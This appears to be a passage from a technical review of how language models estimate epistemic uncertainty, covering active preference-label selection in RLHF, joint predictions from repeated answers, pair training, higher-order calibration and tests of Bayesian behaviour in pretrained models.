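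Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not explain why. One plausible reason is that pushing a model away from its own responses moves probability to other text, which may include text the model would normally never write. The nudge weakens these pushes and adds a general preference for what the model already writes.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The online procedure includes the nudge and the frequent updates but picks its pairs at random, so comparing it with the information-directed procedure nearly isolates the effect of uncertainty. The two procedures also have different heads, but the researchers found that the more complex head did not help the other procedures.

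Online training beat offline training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved on online training by a large margin. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise describes the published curves as showing that online and periodic training help but do not close the gap. Asghari and colleagues do not report how many choices online training alone would need to match 200,000 offline ones, so it's impossible to say exactly how much each step contributed to the tenfold saving.

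The gap between offline and online training also has several causes. Besides the nudge and the fresh responses, the online procedure trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its sixteen responses, and on a second batch of prompts for which it requests no feedback. The periodic procedure is a weak comparison for the headline result because it first retrains after 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 choices it is still identical to offline training.

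The 2026 study has no baseline that chooses pairs without uncertainty estimates, as Boltzmann exploration did in the 2024 study, so it is harder to credit uncertainty for the rest of the benefit. The 2026 study's examples suggest that a simpler rule might capture some of it. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would teach the model almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

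The heads were untrained when they made this selection, so they disagreed only because their random weights reacted to differences between the responses. A rule that picked the two most dissimilar responses might have made similar choices early on. Later in training, the heads should do better than such a rule because they come to agree about differences that earlier choices have already settled.

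Infomax's strong results are also surprising because it clearly lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. Asghari and colleagues do not report a comparison between the two. The change of setting may explain the difference. In 2024 the candidates always came from the same language model, which was not updated, so infomax could request feedback on bad responses indefinitely. In the newer experiments the language model improves as it learns and produces fewer bad responses.

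### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their procedure would match offline training on a billion choices after only one million, a thousandfold saving. They did not run either experiment. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each procedure and extended it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^−b

Here n is the number of choices, and the constants a and b differ between procedures. The win rate is 50 percent at n = a and approaches 100 percent as n grows, and does so faster if b is larger.

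Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices that match n information-directed ones. It grows as n to the power k, where k is the exponent b of the information-directed curve divided by that of the offline curve. The saving, which is this number divided by n, grows as n to the power k − 1. A saving of 10 at 20,000 choices and of 1,000 at a million implies that k is about 2.2. Small changes in k make a large difference. If the saving is exactly 10 at 20,000 choices, these are the projections for a million:

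| k | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected saving | 10 | 71 | 500 | 1,093 | 3,536 |

The offline curve is based on runs of up to 200,000 choices, so using it at a billion extends it by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that both procedures approach a win rate of 100 percent. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, every curve levelled off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If the information-directed curve levelled off before a million choices, the saving would be smaller than projected. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate, it could not catch up with any amount of data, and the ratio would be meaningless. The measured tenfold saving is much better supported than the projection, as The Weekly Salt also points out.

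Other researchers cannot easily check either figure. Asghari and colleagues write that they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results. They leave out settings such as the size of the nudge, and the prompts and simulator are internal to Google.

### Comparisons by other groups

Independent work supports the general idea, though with smaller savings. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SEA, a method that also uses Thompson sampling. SEA draws a reward model at random and takes the response it scores highest as the first of the pair. If the feedback comes from users of a live system, who have to read whatever is picked, SEA chooses the second response by drawing another reward model and taking its highest-scoring response, as in double Thompson sampling. Response quality matters less when the feedback comes from paid raters,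 so SEA then picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) compared its own method, also called AERO, with SEA, online DPO and COPO. Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the language model directly on choices between random pairs of responses. COPO adds a bonus for kinds of responses that the model has rarely tried. AERO uses an ensemble of reward models to select the prompts that need outside feedback. Each reward model votes for the best of twenty responses to a prompt, and AERO requests an outside label if the votes are split or has the ensemble label a pair if they mostly agree.

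The table gives each model's final score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with those of a reference model and the score corrects for length. The number of labels requested is in brackets:

| Method | Qwen, 1.5B | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1 | 8.1 | 29.7 |
| Online DPO | 12.9 (64,000) | 8.8 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
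| SEA | 14.2 (45,300) | 11.5 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3 (31,500) | 11.7 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

The two methods that use an ensemble's uncertainty did best on all three models and used the fewest labels, although the differences between COPO, SEA and AERO on the smaller Llama are within the margin of error. On the 8B model, SEA matched online DPO's final score after 9,300 labels, a quarter of what DPO used, and AERO matched it after 6,600. On Qwen, AERO passed DPO's final score after 6,800 labels, about a ninth of what DPO used. These are single runs, so the ratios are approximate.

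The baseline here is already an online method, so these savings are in addition to any from frequent updating. They still don't isolate the effect of exploration, because SEA and AERO both train the language model partly on labels from their own reward models. Those labels are used for about 30 percent of SEA's training pairs and at least half of AERO's.

Singhal and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the 1B model by sending the same share of prompts for labelling but choosing them at random. In three paired runs, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than random choice at every number of labels. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore helped identify where labels were most useful, in a setting independent of DeepMind's code and models.

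### When the rater is a model

All these language-model experiments used a reward model as the rater. In both DeepMind studies, the same reward model also judged the final results. If it is biased, for example toward certain phrases, a procedure that learns the bias sooner gets a higher win rate, even though people might not prefer its responses. Singhal and colleagues reduced this risk by using AlpacaEval's separate judge.

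Their rater was limited in a different way: it always gave the same answer to the same comparison, so its labels, like the fixed labels in the image datasets, contained no noise. AERO has a filter that discards comparisons it classifies as inherently ambiguous. Removing the filter made little difference, which is unsurprising when no comparison is ambiguous to the rater. Singhal and colleagues name noisy and real human feedback as the next things to test. DeepMind's simulators did include randomness in their answers, so their results are more relevant to distinguishing noise from ignorance, a central purpose of joint predictions.

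Gleave and Irving's negative result, by contrast, came from an experiment with human labels. That experiment also differed from the later ones in many other ways, including its fixed pool of pairs and its lack of prior networks, so the result cannot be attributed to the labels. For the same reason, the later successes do not show that the problem Gleave and Irving found has gone away.

Choices between two responses also provide little information when one is much better than the other. With a reward difference of 6, a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the worse response about once in 400 comparisons, and with a difference of 7 about once in 1,100. Telling these two cases apart takes thousands of labels, and each further point of difference makes picking the worse response almost three times rarer. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* argues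 that, for this reason, earlier online methods need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, whether they explore actively or passively. The problem is worst for questions with objectively correct answers, where raters nearly always make the same choice. The paper proposes an algorithm for which the number of labels needed grows only polynomially, and reports that it needed fewer labels than other exploration methods in experiments.

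## Whether language models can make joint predictions without an add-on

The epinets and ensembles in the feedback experiments are extra networks that someone has to design and train. A language model can produce a joint prediction without them, because its prediction for each piece of text depends on everything before it. To get a joint prediction for two answers to a question x, an evaluator reads the probability of a first answer, adds that answer to the prompt, and reads the probability of a second:

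P(y₁, y₂ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁)

Suppose the true answers come from people who respond separately. Someone who already knew how often people give each answer would learn nothing about the second answer from hearing the first. If the first answer changes the model's prediction for the second, either the model lacked information about the question or the prompt affected its prediction for some other reason. The main difficulty with the approach is telling these two explanations apart.

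### Asking again with the first answer in the prompt

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, used prompts that contain a question, one or more earlier answers, and then the question again. They measured how strongly the answers depend on each other by their mutual information under the model's joint prediction Q:

I = Σ Q(y₁, y₂) ln [Q(y₁, y₂) / (Q(y₁) Q(y₂))]

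They proved that the KL divergence from the model's joint prediction to the true one is at least I. The proof is short. If true answers are independent, each with distribution P, then

d_KL(Q ‖ P × P) = I + d_KL(Q₁ ‖ P) + d_KL(Q₂ ‖ P)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the model's predictions for each answer taken alone. The last two terms can't be negative, so the total is at least I. An evaluator can therefore put a floor under the model's error without knowing any true answers.

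Suppose a model gives Canberra and Sydney 50 percent each as the capital of Australia, and either answer rises to 79 percent once it appears in the prompt. These are the probabilities of the toy network with two hypotheses, so the mutual information I is 0.18 nats, and the model's joint prediction is at least that far from the truth. If the model is instead asked to name any city in Britain, it may spread its probability over hundreds of cities, which gives a high entropy, but I is zero if one person's choice doesn't change its prediction of the next person's. A rule that rejected answers with high entropy would wrongly reject this one. In Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues' experiments, mutual information flagged wrong answers about as well as an entropy measure when most questions had one right answer, and better when the test included many questions with several right answers.

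The bound works in one direction only, so low mutual information doesn't show that a model is right. A model that always answers "Sydney", whatever the prompt contains, has a mutual information of zero and is still wrong. High mutual information isn't itself a fault in the joint prediction, since a forecaster who has never flipped the fixed coin should predict that its flips will match.

### When the model is only copying

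Because text often repeats itself, a language model may raise the probability of an answer merely because the answer has just appeared. But if the prompt mentions Leeds and then asks for a British city again, the model may treat this as a request for a different city and lower the probability of Leeds. Both effects create dependence between answers, even in a model that has learned accurately how people choose cities.

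A model's tendency to copy from its prompt is partly related to its ignorance. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues found that repeating a wrong answer many times hardly lowered the probability of the right one on questions the model could answer confidently, but quickly and sharply lowered it on others. Du and colleagues measured how far added context reduced the entropy of a model's answers about particular places and people. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, similarly interpret a large reduction as a sign of "shaky knowledge". But Du and colleagues also used the same kind of measurement to compare how persuasive different contexts were, so a single measurement reflects both the model's lack of knowledge and the persuasiveness of the prompt.

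A possible control is to show the same answer in a form that carries no evidence, such as a word drawn at random from a list, and subtract its effect. This would be imperfect, because a model may respond differently to the two prompts for reasons unrelated to evidence. Training offers a more direct solution.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict the first, then the second with the first visible. The loss is the ordinary log loss on the pair. Copying the first answer lowers the loss only when people's answers agree more often than the model would otherwise expect, so the model learns to copy by the right amount. They call this copying "cheating", by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbour's paper only when unsure.

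After training, the model needs no second person. The evaluator presents the model's own answer y as if an expert had given it and compares two probabilities:

V = P(y | x) × [P(y | x, y) − P(y | x)]

C = P(y | x) / P(y | x, y)

If the pair predictions are calibrated, V is the variance of the true probability of y around the model's estimate. For the toy network, V is 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145. Its square root is 0.38, which is the distance of both 0.88 and 0.12 from 0.5. The ratio C measures confidence and equals 1 when the model's probability is exactly right. The average of 1 − C over a set of responses is an upper limit on the share of those responses that the experts would never have given.

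Johnson and colleagues tested the ratio on a small transformer that they trained to make true statements about the digits of π. The training data covered early digits more often than late ones, and the wording varied at random. These are three of its statements about digit 2,506, which it had not learned:

| Statement | Probability at first | Probability after seeing it once | C |
|---|---|---|---|
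| "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| "That's the number six" | 0.96% | 3.3% | 0.29 |
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

All three probabilities are low at first, partly because there are many ways to phrase an answer. The ratio removes the effect of phrasing. Suppose experts use a sentence with probability a when it is true and never when it is false, and the model gives it probability q of being true. The first prediction is then q × a. An expert's use of the sentence proves it true, so the second prediction is a, and the ratio of the first to the second is q. The model therefore behaves as though the digit has about a 53 percent chance of being even and a 9 percent chance of being seven.

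Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit of 1 − C. Filtering by C let through no more false statements than filtering by probability or by agreement among repeated samples, and often fewer. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. It occasionally reached 10,000 or more when the first answer was garbled. The guarantee depends on the model being calibrated over pairs of whole sentences, which is harder than being calibrated over single labels.

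The same method can prevent dangerous imitation. In a second test, a model learned to copy experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. If the model had imitated the experts directly, it would have crossed at random when the patch was hidden. Restricted to paths with C within 0.05 of 1, the model crossed when it could see the patch and went around the lake when it couldn't.

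### How pair training compares with an epinet

Johnson and colleagues also ran the comparison that the image benchmarks with fixed labels could not provide. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that at least 50 people each labelled independently, so some pictures are known to be ambiguous. They compared the variance that each method predicted with its actual squared error, which should match on average:

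| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, all uncertainty treated as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble of 8 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The copying rule from the discussion of dyadic sampling, shown in the first row, overstates epistemic uncertainty by a factor of two. The epinet understates it, predicting only about a fifth of its actual error. So even if the epinet gained on the earlier benchmarks by predicting that labels would agree, it did not behave like the copying rule here.

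The comparison somewhat disadvantages the epinet. All methods saw the same labels, but the researchers deliberately tuned for likelihood rather than the quality of the variance, which tends to favour a prior network that is too weak. On a harder version of the task, with extra classes and scrambled pixels, the epinet predicted about half of its actual error. The ensemble's predicted variance stayed at 0.014 even though its error had nearly tripled. Training on pairs still gave estimates that were close to correct.

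Few datasets have second answers. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that using each label twice is not a substitute. A model trained this way can estimate only the total uncertainty, because it learns that the second answer always equals the first.

### Using more than two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from pairs to any number of labels. In its example, a model looks at many X-rays and gives each patient a 50 percent chance of needing a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, like the fair coin, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, like a mix of fixed coins. Telling these two cases apart takes opinions from at least two doctors on each scan.

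A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same prediction, the spread of true label distributions matches the spread that the model predicts. Its estimate of ambiguity is then correct on average over those inputs, however the data arose, but may be wrong for any one of them. A model that made the same prediction for every X-ray could be higher-order calibrated, and its estimate of how much uncertainty further learning could remove would correctly be high.

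Nobody can observe a true label distribution directly, so the practical version compares sets of k labels. This amounts to calibrating a joint prediction of order k for k copies of one input. Ahdritz and colleagues do it without retraining the network:

1. Sort images into 100 groups, by the class that the network rates highest and by how high it rates it.
2. Gather k labels for each of several thousand images and convert each set into proportions.
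3. For a new image, find its group and treat that group's collection of proportions as the plausible label distributions.

The collection serves as an ensemble. A joint prediction comes from drawing one set of proportions at random and using it for every copy of the image.

Two labels per input are enough to find the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but recovering their whole distribution takes many more. With k labels per input, the proven limit on the error includes a term equal to the number of classes divided by 2√k. For ten classes and 50 labels per input, that term is 0.71, on a scale with a maximum of 2.

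In practice the method did better than this limit suggests. On CIFAR-10H, with half the images for calibration and half for testing, the average errors in estimated ambiguity were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 label per image | 0.501 |
| Ensemble of 8 | 0.308 |
| Epinet | 0.307 |
| 2 labels per image | 0.307 |
| 5 labels per image | 0.158 |
| 10 labels per image | 0.088 |
| 50 labels per image | 0.026 |

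On this measure, an epinet with default settings does about as well as having a second label for each calibration image. The epinet had no access to repeated labels, so the table reflects differences in available information more than differences in the quality of the methods. The absolute figures are also puzzling. Ahdritz and colleagues put the average entropy of people's labels at 0.17, so a model that estimated no ambiguity for any image would be wrong by only that much on average. The errors in the table must use some other scale or weighting, so only the comparison between rows is safe.

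Language models fit this scheme less well than image classifiers. The number of possible label combinations grows exponentially with k, which rules out free text unless someone first groups the answers into a few categories. Many outcomes also happen only once, such as what happens to a particular patient. A developer training a small model on a large one's answers can sample as many as needed, but calibration then measures the small model's uncertainty about the large model rather than either model's uncertainty about the world.

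*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a condition that evaluators can check with one label per input. The condition groups inputs by the whole predicted distribution, including its spread, and requires the predicted mean to match the observed frequency in each group. This catches a model whose 50 percent forecasts come true 70 percent of the time when its reported uncertainty is high and 30 percent of the time when it is low. The condition doesn't test whether the reported spread is correct, so a forecaster who swapped the fair coin and the fixed coin would pass.

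### The case that pretrained models are already Bayesian

All these methods need repeated labels or careful prompts. Ye and Namkoong (2024) argue in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that ordinary pretraining can already produce the ability to make joint predictions if the model is exchangeable, meaning that it gives a sequence of observations the same probability in any order. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any such model of an endless sequence is equivalent to a Bayesian model with a hidden quantity, beliefs about it, and observations that are independent once that quantity is known.

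An evaluator can sample from a language model's implied distribution for a hidden quantity by having the model generate future data, even if the quantity appears nowhere in the model. In a run of coin flips, the hidden quantity is the coin's bias, or long-run share of heads, so uncertainty about it is uncertainty about flips not yet seen. Suppose the prompt contains three heads and one tail. The model generates thousands more flips, each conditioned on all the earlier ones, and the share of heads in the complete sequence is one draw of the bias. Repeating this gives a spread of draws, which for a Bayesian who began with every bias equally likely would average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues' bandit algorithm generates missing outcomes in the same way.

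Pretraining rewards joint prediction because the log losses on the parts of a sequence add up to a joint log loss. Ye and Namkoong treat whole observations, such as question-and-answer pairs, as the parts, since nobody would expect individual words to be exchangeable. Standard transformers are not exchangeable, because they encode the position of each item. Ye and Namkoong describe their contribution as conceptual and use deliberately simple examples. In these examples, a model 41 times smaller came much closer to the exact beliefs when they enforced exchangeability by changing which earlier items it could attend to.

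### Tests on real language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether real models meet a weaker condition, the martingale property. It requires that a model's prediction stay the same on average after the model adds data it generated itself. Someone who starts with every bias of a coin equally likely and sees three heads and a tail gives the next flip a 4/6 chance of heads. An imagined head would raise this to 5/7, and an imagined tail would lower it to 4/7. The average, weighted by the chance of each flip, is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6. If a model moved to 0.9 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, its average would rise to 0.77, although it had received no new information. Falck and colleagues call such a change an "introspective hallucination".

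For example, a drug company might have results for 50 of 100 patients and ask a language model to fill in the rest. Without the martingale property, the model's forecast for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last.

Their experiments used coin flips, numbers from a normal distribution, and short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. The models were Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model saw between 20 and 100 or so observations and continued the sequence many times. The researchers then checked three things against a Bayesian model given the same data:

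- whether the average stayed constant along the imagined sequence;
- whether the dependence between imagined observations stayed the same however far apart they were;
- whether the spread of the resulting estimates shrank at the right rate as the prompt grew.

With 50 observed flips and 25 imagined ones, most models passed the first two checks, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 imagined flips, the models failed more often. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient data. On the third check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closest to the Bayesian rate.

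Some failure over long sequences is expected, because a model that goes wrong at 1 percent of steps has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore emphasised short sequences and removed outliers, so the failures they report are not just the result of a few bad samples. They suggest that instruction-tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the older GPT-3. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuning damages calibration.

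The results don't contradict Ye and Namkoong, whose theorem applies only if a model is exchangeable, but they show that these models don't meet that condition in practice. It is less clear how much this matters for decisions, because a model can fail an exact test and still make useful joint predictions, and Falck and colleagues did not measure joint log loss.

A model could also pass the first two checks and still greatly exaggerate its uncertainty. If it copied its first generated flip for the rest of the sequence, its average and dependence would stay constant. Only the third check would reveal the problem, because the model's spread would not shrink as real data accumulated.

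### Sampling a hypothesis in words

If a model's beliefs are not coherent when it continues a sequence, a developer can make the reasoning explicit. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had language models carry out posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. One model writes a specific hypothesis about the environment that is plausible given a written summary of current beliefs. A second chooses the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and uses the same hypothesis for the whole episode. A third revises the summary based on what happened.

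In a word-guessing game, for example, the hypothesis would be one word that fits all the clues so far. The written hypothesis serves the same purpose as an epistemic index held fixed for an episode. Arumugam and Griffiths found that these agents explored considerably better than other language model agents in tasks where exploration mattered.

This is evidence about decisions, which joint predictions are meant to inform, but it doesn't show that the probabilities behind those decisions are right. The procedure doesn't ensure that the model proposes each hypothesis as often as the evidence warrants, and if the model never proposes the right one, the agent will not try it.

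### Uncertainty about the question

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would widen the meaning of epistemic uncertainty for language models. Machine learning researchers usually locate it in a model's weights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define it instead as whatever uncertainty an available experiment could reduce, where the experiment may be a clarifying question, a different prompt template or a new set of examples. With C for the added context and H for entropy, the reducible part is

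H(Y | x) − average over C of H(Y | x, C)

If C is another person's answer to the same question, this is the mutual information that Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues use. Other choices of C can give different results. Suppose someone asks who won the final without saying whether they mean the men's or the women's. Half of the people who answer have the men's final in mind and half the women's, and the model knows both winners. One person's answer then gives the model no information about the next person's, so the joint prediction shows no epistemic uncertainty. But asking which final the user meant would remove all 0.69 nats of the model's uncertainty about the answer. Joint predictions over repeated answers can't detect this kind of uncertainty, which matters when an assistant is deciding whether to ask a question before it acts.

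The definition also clears up some confusion in the literature. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point to a study that classes uncertainty as aleatoric, and so irreducible, but proposes to reduce it by asking the user for clarification. Young's point about the source of the extra data leads to much the same conclusion. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has to name the possible sources of uncertainty in advance and obtain examples of each, which may take a lot of work. The formula also has the problem of copying, because a persuasive but irrelevant context can reduce entropy too.

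### Estimates from small draft models

Some systems already run small language models next to a large one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which speeds up generation. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several drafts to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty about each token. With q_k for the prediction of draft k, q for the drafts' average and p for the large model's prediction, averaged over plausible versions of its weights, the estimate is

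average of d_KL(q_k ‖ q) + d_KL(q ‖ p)

The first part measures how much the drafts disagree, and the second measures how far their average is from the large model. Park and colleagues train each draft on a separate portion of text generated by the large model to keep the drafts from becoming too similar.

The method assumes that the drafts differ in the way plausible versions of the large model would, and this assumption can fail badly. If the large model gives the right token a probability of 99 percent, and two weak drafts both give it 50 percent and put the rest on one other token, the drafts agree perfectly but the second part is 1.6 nats. The estimate of the large model's epistemic uncertainty is then high only because the drafts are weak.

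Park and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems, with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and draft models of 3 billion. Training the drafts on separate data lowered the estimation error from 0.327 to 0.204. But they took the "true" uncertainty to be the disagreement among copies of the large model with random noise added to their weights. This disagreement measures how sensitive the model is to noise, which may have little to do with what it would learn from more data.

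The trained drafts scored 0.784 at detecting wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Untrained drafts scored 0.785, and a method that ran noisy copies of the large model scored 0.782. So the special training improved the match with the simulated uncertainty but not the detection of errors. Six drafts of 3 billion parameters and one pass of the large model take 8 percent more computation than the three noisy passes they replace, by the paper's detailed count, or 25 percent less according to another of its tables. Six drafts of 1 billion parameters save 42 percent, with a slightly lower detection score of 0.778.

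As published, the method evaluates one token at a time and makes no joint prediction. It could make one if each draft predicted a whole set of answers before the predictions were averaged, as in any ensemble. That would measure the drafts' epistemic uncertainty, but the large model's uncertainty would still have to be inferred from it.

### The missing test of current models

None of these studies tested the frontier models of 2026. The newest model Falck and colleagues tested was GPT-4, the largest Park and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters, and Johnson and colleagues trained their own small networks. Current models might be much better at treating earlier answers as evidence, or they might be worse at it because of further training as assistants.

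Existing theory is enough for a suitable test, which would need multiple-choice questions that many people have answered independently, including some on which people disagree and some that the model is unlikely to know. The evaluator would show the model a few of the answers, ask it to predict the next person's, and add up the log losses. Comparing the total with two baselines, one that treats all answers as independent and one that expects them all to match, would show whether the model can distinguish disagreement among people from its own ignorance of an answer they share. Shuffling the order of the answers would also test exchangeability. If the developer doesn't release the model's probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them by sampling each prediction repeatedly, which is practical for a handful of options but not for free text.
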